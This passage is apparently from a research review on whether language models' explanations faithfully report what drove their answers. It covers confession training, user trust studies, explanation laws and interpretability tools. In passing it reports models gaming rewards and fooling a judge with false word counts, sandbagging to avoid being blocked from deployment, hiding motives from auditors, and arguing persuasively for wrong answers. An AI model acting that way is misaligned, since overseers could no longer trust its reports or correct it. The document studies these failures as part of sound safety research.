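The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time. The researchers measured success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ across a set of questions.

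They first trained the models on the simpler task of answering yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to .54 for Llama and from .11 to .55 for Qwen. But when the researchers asked the same models to explain their answers, the models still failed to mention what had influenced them. They often gave generic explanations or said the word had not affected the decision.

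A model can thus learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. A model that leaves an influence out of its explanation, as in the earlier failures, may still be able to report it when asked directly. An auditor who suspects a particular influence may learn more by asking about it specifically than by asking "why?".

Rewarding the explanations themselves did make the models disclose more of what influenced them. For inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention reached .54 for Llama and .40 for Qwen. (For inserted opinions, the paper prints the same scores for both kinds of training, to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.) The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly from one kind of insertion to the other. Training Llama on words had a weak effect on opinions, with a correlation of .18, and training it on opinions didn't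 help with words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. The models had not started copying out the question to ensure they mentioned the influence. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention an influence by accident, but they also give the reader less information.

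A more serious problem is that the researchers labelled the influential insertions before training and never updated the labels, although training could change the model's answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions changing to match the old labels, rather than from the model better disclosing what influenced them. The researchers didn't measure this effect, but they propose recalculating the labels during training.

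### Better scores on one test

Inserting one word at a time covers very little of what might influence an answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) scored every meaningful word in the question using LIME, which removes different sets of words and measures the effects. They scored the words once for their effect on the answer and once for their effect on the explanation, then compared the two rankings. If the same words ranked highly in both, they counted the explanation as consistent with the answer.

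For each question, the model wrote five explanations, and the researchers trained it to prefer the most consistent one to the least consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average correlation between the rankings rose from .18 to .21. Training only on the most consistent explanations lowered it to .11. The gains from training on both kinds were small, but they carried over to other sets of questions.

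They largely disappeared, however, when the researchers measured consistency with a different attribution tool. Admoni and colleagues infer that each tool measures a different kind of importance. They compared LIME with a tool called LIG, which estimates importance from how sensitive the output is to each word. On more than 10,000 questions, the two tools ranked the same one of the five explanations best about 20% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, though the researchers call the agreement moderate. If the tools differ on which explanation is more faithful, a model trained on one of them may be learning little more than how to score well on that tool.

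The measure can also disagree with what an explanation claims. LIME shows which words in the question affected the wording of the explanation. An explanation could depend heavily on the word "windy" while stating that the wind made no difference.

The problem extends beyond attribution tools. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes FaithMATE, a method for training a model on any of several measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness. Some measures change the text, and others make the model forget a reasoning step. Gains on one text-changing measure did not consistently carry over to other text-changing measures. An improvement on the measure a developer trained on therefore shows very little about faithfulness in general.

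A model can also score well with vague explanations. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B state rules for how it handles requests, such as those for hate speech, and rewarded it when the rules matched its behaviour. In early versions, models often drifted towards stating that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. This may be true by the model's own standard of safety, but it doesn't help anyone predict which requests the model will refuse.

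The researchers responded by requiring each rule to specify what the model would write, what it wouldn't, and under what conditions. They also used a panel of judge models with conflicting ethical outlooks, expecting them to disagree about vague rules. After this training, Gemini used Llama's rules to predict which of 400 borderline requests Llama would refuse. The original rules had made its predictions slightly worse than no rules, but the new ones removed 81% of its errors. The method still needs both requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. Qwen3 8B refused so few that training couldn't favour a precise rule over a vague one.

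Pres and colleagues also achieved consistency by keeping the rules fixed and training the model to obey them. This cut the rate of harmful compliance on a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. It didn't make the rules more informative, and Gemini's predictions were worse with the rules than without them. When a model's explanations and behaviour come to agree, it is therefore worth checking whether the explanations or the behaviour changed.

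### Rewarding honesty about conduct

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for honestly reporting what it did. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, another message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

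In one example, a user asked for a letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The model ended each sentence with "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts were wrong. It then wrote in its confession that it had failed to meet the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to succeed. Even if the model could also fool the judge of its confession half the time, it would do better to confess as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. A true confession is easy to support because the model can point to the cheat.

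In one experiment that supports this, researchers had a weak judge that was bad at counting words grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

The incentive to confess honestly depends on keeping the reward for confessions separate from the reward for the task. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could stop working if developers used them to train away the behaviour they reveal. Such training would favour models that behave well, but also models that behave badly and hide it.

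OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the probability that the model breaks an instruction *and* then fails to confess, not the share of violations that go unconfessed. If the model broke instructions in 200 of 1,000 tasks and failed to confess in 44 of those 200, the rate would be 4.4%, but 22% of the violations would have gone unconfessed.

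Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty gives a model a reason to report what it has noticed but doesn't help it notice more. A model that wrongly believes its sentence has 12 words will say so in its confession too. The tests were designed to provoke bad answers rather than dishonest confessions, so they provide little evidence about a model that is trying to conceal something.

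A confession is mostly about what the model did, which is easier to check than why, because the reason may not appear anywhere in the conversation. In one test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. When the researchers read them, they found that in most of these cases the model had admitted to submitting wrong answers but had not said that it did so to stay below the limit.

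Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They did not find this surprising, since confessions are about wrongdoing. Gemma could make a completely honest confession about the holiday loan, stating that it had considered the applicant's income, credit score and purpose as instructed, and the applicant would still not learn about the tone.

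## How people respond to self-explanations and how they are used

Most people read a chatbot's reasons to decide whether to accept its answer, not to learn how the model works. A good explanation would lead them to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but an explanation can also make every answer sound better. Researchers test which happens by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations.

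In most of these studies, the researchers chose the answer and had a model write reasons for it. The results therefore show how people respond to this kind of text, whether or not it reflects what led a model to an answer.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults factual questions that most people get wrong. Each question had two possible answers, and participants saw replies from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, people agreed with 67.2% of its right answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, agreement rose to 78.2% for right answers and 82.8% for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28% when the answer was wrong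 and by slightly more when it was right.

Links to sources worked better. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that those in actual chatbots often aren't.

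In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they could understand but mostly couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

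| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their data support this only weakly, and only for one-sided arguments. The chain of thought made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should do. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance.

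An older experiment seems more favourable to explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people, 16 in each group, checked claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Those who saw only the claims judged 59% correctly, compared with 74% for those who also read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. A third group read Wikipedia passages instead and did about as well, at 73%, but took two and a half times as long.

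However, ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done better by agreeing with it every time. The benefit may have come mostly from the verdict, since the comparison group didn't see one. When ChatGPT was wrong, readers of its explanations judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

### Arguments for wrong answers

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) tested how convincing models can make wrong answers. The researchers gave models common-sense questions, each with a wrong but tempting answer, and told them to convince the audience that the answer was "definitely correct". One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble". Paid raters scored how convincing the wrong answers were from 1 to 5, before and after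 reading the arguments. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness", meaning that the explanation helps the reader believe something false. All three increases were statistically significant, but two were tiny. Even before the raters read the arguments, ratings from the three groups differed by up to 0.78 points, apparently for the same answers. That difference is larger than the change any of the arguments produced. The models were also told to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary request for reasons has this effect.

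*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with better controls. The researchers took 100 common-sense questions, each with one right and one wrong option, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each option. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. People recruited online gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the options were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these with earlier ratings of the same options without arguments.

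Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong options by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other, but lowered the ratings of right options by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. Alternatively, any argument may pull ratings towards the middle of the scale. That would explain both changes, but not why wrong options averaged about 2.8 with an argument in favour and 1.9 with an argument against. The content of the arguments therefore mattered, even on questions where people can rely on their own common sense.

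The largest of these experiments, reported in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), measured trust in answers to exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote explanations in various styles for both right and wrong answers. Each of 205 people rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7 and said what they had based each rating on. They cited the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

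People who relied on what they already knew did much better, with trust averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The most trusted explanations of wrong answers cited research or statistics in a neutral tone, while those that used flattery or emotional appeals were generally trusted less.

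The near tie is less alarming than it sounds, because people who spot a mistake often credit their own knowledge. Looking only at ratings based on the explanation therefore leaves out many cases in which they caught the error. Fan and colleagues also showed an explanation with every answer, so their study doesn't show how much trust the explanations added. It does suggest that when people have only the explanation to judge by, they can't tell a good one from a bad one.

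### Helping readers find the mistake

Some explanations help people catch errors, particularly when the error is visible in the text. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. However, 19 people said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, and several cited the answer about Brazil.

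The layout of an explanation may also affect how well people find errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looking for the faulty step in a model's reasoning found the exact step 85.2% of the time when it was shown as an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time when it was shown as an ordinary chain of thought.

A different layout had no such benefit in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Eighty people checked Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to four math word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. One group of 37 read solutions that the model had written in separate, self-contained steps with clickable cross-references, and the other 43 people read an ordinary chain of thought. The first group rated its format easier to use (6.09 versus 5.69 out of 7) and more useful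 (5.83 versus 5.43). But it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any advantage.

A developer who had asked those users only for their opinion would have concluded that the new layout was an improvement. Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of R1's chains of thought, even though the one-sided arguments came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in producing the answers.

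### Reasons a reader can check

All these studies measured whether people could spot a wrong answer. A false account of how the model reached its answer is harder to spot, because it may contain no visible mistake. For example, Claude incorrectly said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

"Because" can introduce both a justification and a cause. If Gemma writes that it rejected a loan because borrowing for a holiday is a bad sign, the sentence means both that such loans are risky and that this consideration led to the rejection. A loan officer can dispute the justification using repayment records, without knowing anything about Gemma, but nothing in the text can confirm that the consideration caused the rejection.

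Users often don't distinguish a plausible explanation from an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they understood its replies. Nine took the replies as at least somewhat accurate accounts of how the system had reached its answer, especially when they listed sources or steps. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea, and one of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". According to Palod and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people who saw only unfaithful explanations trusted them as much as people who saw only genuine ones.

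Asking a model whether its answer is correct doesn't provide an independent check either. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Sarkar, drawing on press reports, writes that one of the lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. ChatGPT replied that they were, and that they could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The law firm later said that it had acted in good faith and had not imagined that software could invent cases.

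The reassurance came from the same model that had invented the cases, and nobody had looked them up. A search of either database would have shown that they did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT to confirm its answer, not to explain it, but a user who asks "why?" to find out whether an answer is right is in a similar position. The reply may contain something the user can check elsewhere, such as a calculation or a citation, but it helps verify the answer only if the user checks it.

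### Legal duties to give reasons

A company that uses a model to make decisions about people may be legally required to explain those decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. In the commentary's example, if the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

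This duty requires lenders to state the causes of a rejection, even odd ones. A chatty writing style is at least as odd a reason as an old car, and it rarely appears in models' explanations. Tone changed Gemma's approval rate by only a few percentage points, so it was probably not a principal reason for most rejections. But a lender that copied Gemma's reasoning into its letters would not know which letters were accurate. The lender could use the reasoning as a first draft, but it would have to establish the actual reasons another way.

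Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right, but the European Commission has since proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the right depends.

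A self-explanation could not fully meet this duty. A model normally has no information about whether a loan officer reviewed its output or simply approved it, so the bank has to explain the system's role. An officer who weighed the application independently can explain the main elements of the decision by giving their own reasons. If the officer just followed the model, the bank faces the same problem as an American lender, although Article 86 is less explicit about how accurate the reasons must be.

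Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on automated credit checks, which is based on data protection law, suggests that a company could explain a result by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed it. A model can propose such a change, and the company can check it by running the model again. This check is essential because models usually fail when asked for the smallest change that would flip their answer.

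### Explanations as arguments

If readers can check a model's justifications but not the causes of its answers, they could ask only for justifications. Sarkar holds that chatbots cannot report how they reached an answer, but still thinks their explanations can help users think critically. In Sarkar's proposed design, a chatbot asked to explain itself would reply "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", then offer arguments for and against its answer and state that these are not an explanation of it.

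Sarkar argues that users mostly need help with a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and an account of the network's computation would only get in the way. Sarkar also suggests prompting users to reflect, and cites evidence that questions such as "what do I understand from the text so far?" improve reading comprehension. That evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from tests of the proposed disclaimer. The disclaimer is also too strong, since some models can report some facts about their internal states. A warning that the explanation may be wrong would be more accurate.

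Researchers have also tested the other half of the proposal, arguments on both sides. In Palod's study, the group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the groups were small. Si and colleagues found that such arguments significantly reduced people's reliance on ChatGPT when it was wrong, but people did no better overall than those who read the Wikipedia passages. One drawback is that the model has to argue both sides even when there is no sensible argument for one of them. When ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that Neptune has 14 and that this contradicted the claim. A careful reader would notice the error, but on a harder subject a bad argument might pass for a real objection.

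Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more broadly for judging explanations by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. They also suggest having models translate the output of more technical explanation tools into plain language, and checking the translation separately because the model may add or omit causal claims. To measure actionability, they propose experiments similar to the studies above, comparing people's decisions with and without explanations.

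They also say that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This seems to conflict with their view that the value of these explanations isn't in showing how a model reached its conclusion. If the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records, it shouldn't matter whether that evidence influenced the model.

The conflict mostly disappears once we consider what the person will do with the explanation. A doctor who orders a test because the model pointed out a symptom is relying on a claim about the patient, and needs that claim to be true. A rejected applicant who reapplies for a purpose other than a holiday is relying on a claim about the model, and so is an engineer who changes the training data because a model attributed its mistakes to a particular feature. For the applicant and the engineer, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it leads them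 to fix something that wasn't the problem.

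## Comparison with other ways of making models transparent

Asking a model to explain itself is only one way to learn about it. Researchers can also measure how much each part of the input affected the output, replace the network with a model simple enough to read, trace the computation behind an answer, or have a second model translate the network's activations into words.

### Scoring the parts of an input

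Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method, occlusion, removes one part, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, and $N$ is the full set of parts, the score of part $i$ is

$$\mathrm{occ}_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Suppose a model reads the review "A superb, moving film" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is positive. Without "superb" the probability is 0.85, without "moving" it is 0.80, and without either word it is 0.50. Occlusion scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is removed, so "superb" gets 0.05 and "moving" gets 0.10. Both words look unimportant, although together they raise the probability by 0.40. Removing just one has little effect because the other is enough to keep the probability high.

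LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), removes many combinations of words and finds the simple sum that best predicts the model's outputs. The sum includes one number for each word present, and these numbers are the scores. Versions closer to the original text count for more. The review has only four versions. If a version with one word missing counts a quarter as much as the full review, and the version with both missing counts a sixteenth as much, "superb" gets 0.10 and "moving" gets 0.15.

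SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Imagine adding the words to an empty review one at a time, in every possible order. Each word gets credit for the change it makes when it arrives, and SHAP averages these changes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(P_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - f(P_{\pi,i})\big],$$

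where $n$ is the number of parts, $\pi$ runs over all the orders, and $P_{\pi,i}$ contains the parts that come before $i$ in that order. "Superb" adds 0.30 if it arrives first and 0.05 if it arrives second, so its score is 0.175.

| Method | "superb" | "moving" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| SHAP | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.40 |

None of these scores is a mistake. Occlusion measures how the output changes when one word is removed, while SHAP divides the whole effect among all the words. There are several reasonable ways to measure how much a word mattered, which may partly explain why the two attribution tools that Admoni and colleagues compared agreed so rarely.

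The three methods work on any model that a researcher can run on edited text, and they don't rely on the model's honesty, but they take many runs. A text with 20 parts has more than a million possible versions, so SHAP software tests only a sample of them. All three methods also have the problems with blanked-out text that Herrewijnen and colleagues described.

A more basic limit is that attribution can score only the parts into which somebody has divided the text. The chatty tone of the loan application was spread over many phrases, so each phrase might get a small score, and the applicant couldn't tell from a list of the top phrases that style was the problem. An explanation in words could name the tone, but Gemma's explanations almost never did.

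### Attribution against asking

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues made an early comparison in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They had ChatGPT label film reviews and score the importance of the words, then compared its scores with those from occlusion and LIME. ChatGPT's scores did about as well on the usual tests of faithfulness but singled out quite different words. Its scores also took much less computation, since ChatGPT produced them along with the label.

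It is unclear why the methods tied despite disagreeing. Perhaps several different sets of words would each have been enough for the label, as in the example with "superb" and "moving", or the tests may have been too coarse to separate a good list from a mediocre one. The result comes from a 2023 model and is weak evidence about current ones.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a newer comparison, uses simulatability. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer, across 1,204 pairs of questions. For the attributions, a version of SHAP adapted to generated text found the most important word or sentence in the passage, and a fixed template reported it ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences").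 The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
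| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

On this test, asking the model "why?" afterwards helped much less than an attribution tool that pointed to a sentence, and the chain of thought helped more than either. In the rewording row, GPT-4o mini turned the tool's output into a smoother sentence, which helped far less than the stiff template containing a whole sentence from the passage.

Much of the gain from chains of thought seems to come from facts about the passage rather than facts about the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions about Llama and an average of 18.2 points to predictions about the other two models. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. When the second question asks when that office was founded, anyone who has read the reasoning can guess that the model will decline to answer.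 Hong and Roth also tried using the explanations to train a smaller model to imitate the first one. Only chains of thought helped consistently in that test, so the advantage of attributions over ordinary self-explanations may depend on how an experiment uses the explanations.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin would avoid both kinds of explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that decisions about matters such as bail and credit should come from models that people can read directly. She also argued that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched it on every input would be an equivalent model and make the black box unnecessary.

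Rudin gives an example of a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years and is simple enough to state in one sentence. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 factors.

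Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of past offences. But finding the best short list of rules among all possible lists is a hard computing problem, experts have to help choose the columns, and a company will struggle to sell a formula that a customer could copy onto a card.

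The claim about accuracy doesn't carry over to free text. Nobody has a short list of rules that would let a computer read a letter or hold a conversation, and for those tasks Elton's expectation that simple models would not replace deep networks has held up. Rudin's argument therefore doesn't help someone understand a chatbot, but it does bear on the earlier decision of whether to use a chatbot to approve loans at all.

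A lender could use a language model only to copy facts from an application into a form, and then use a scorecard to make the decision. Suppose applicants get two points for a credit score above 700 and two for requesting less than half a year's income, and the lender approves anyone with at least three points. The applicant whom Gemma rejected had a credit score of 743 and wanted $73,937 on an income of $197,930. This applicant would get four points and be approved whether the application was chatty or formal, as long as the language model copied the figures correctly.

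Such a card can still be unfair. Rudin's example uses age and sex, and a rule about postcodes could disadvantage an ethnic group without mentioning ethnicity. But anyone can read the rule and dispute it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's explanations almost never mentioned the ethnicity that had changed its loan decisions.

### Activation oracles

Another option for a model that is too complex to read is to have a second model describe its activations. The description looks like a self-explanation because it is also fluent text from a language model, but the second model receives the first model's activations and usually not the conversation.

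Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer questions about activations. The researcher runs the model under study, called the target, and saves its activations at some of the words. The prompt for the oracle contains placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the software adds the saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same size:

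$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Training used about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the target had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

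The hardest tests used target models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, the target model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read the model's internals. The oracle's training data included no activations from models with secrets.

It is still wrong four times out of five, and a user can't easily tell when. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles usually give an answer even when they have little information, because they weren't trained to express doubt. They also found that prompting a model worked well enough for some everyday purposes, such as catching made-up facts.

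### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026 need neither a question nor examples with known answers. They consist of two modified copies of the target:

1. The verbaliser receives a single activation, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
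2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation from it.

Training adjusts both so that the reconstructed activation comes as close as possible to the original. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ a description of activation $h$, the quantity to reduce is the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

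The researchers report success as the share of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions remove 60% to 80% of the error that the average would leave.

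This loss doesn't require English, so the two copies could develop a private code and score just as well. Some early runs did collapse into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text before each activation. This alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French, and the score hardly fell.

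In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written any of the next, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"), but it shows that the descriptions can pick out something that affects what Claude writes.

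In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian example, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which might have been the cue. Claude also answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers guessed that the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. They searched the data and found examples.

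A self-explanation can't supply a cause like this, and the descriptions didn't either. They indicated that Claude was treating the user as a Russian speaker, and people worked out the cause.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description for the carrot couplet includes the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean history, includes a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

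Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading an autoencoder's descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method. It also reports a game in which auditors had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder won only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

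Compute also limits the method. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, for the reinforcement learning alone. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens.

### Why not just ask?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this question for a model that suspects it is being tested. Their descriptions indicated such a suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use. One could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but the researchers give two reasons for preferring the descriptions.

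First, a model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and connect clues it hadn't connected earlier, so it may sincerely report a suspicion it didn't have at the time. The verbaliser receives only one activation from one moment, so it has less information from which to make such inferences. Second, a deceptive model might lie in its answer, while training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation completely, regardless of what the target would disclose.

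Both reasons seem sound, but the verbaliser is itself a language model, and the researchers concede that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A description that mentions a test might be the verbaliser's guess about the situation, just as a self-explanation can be the model's guess about itself.

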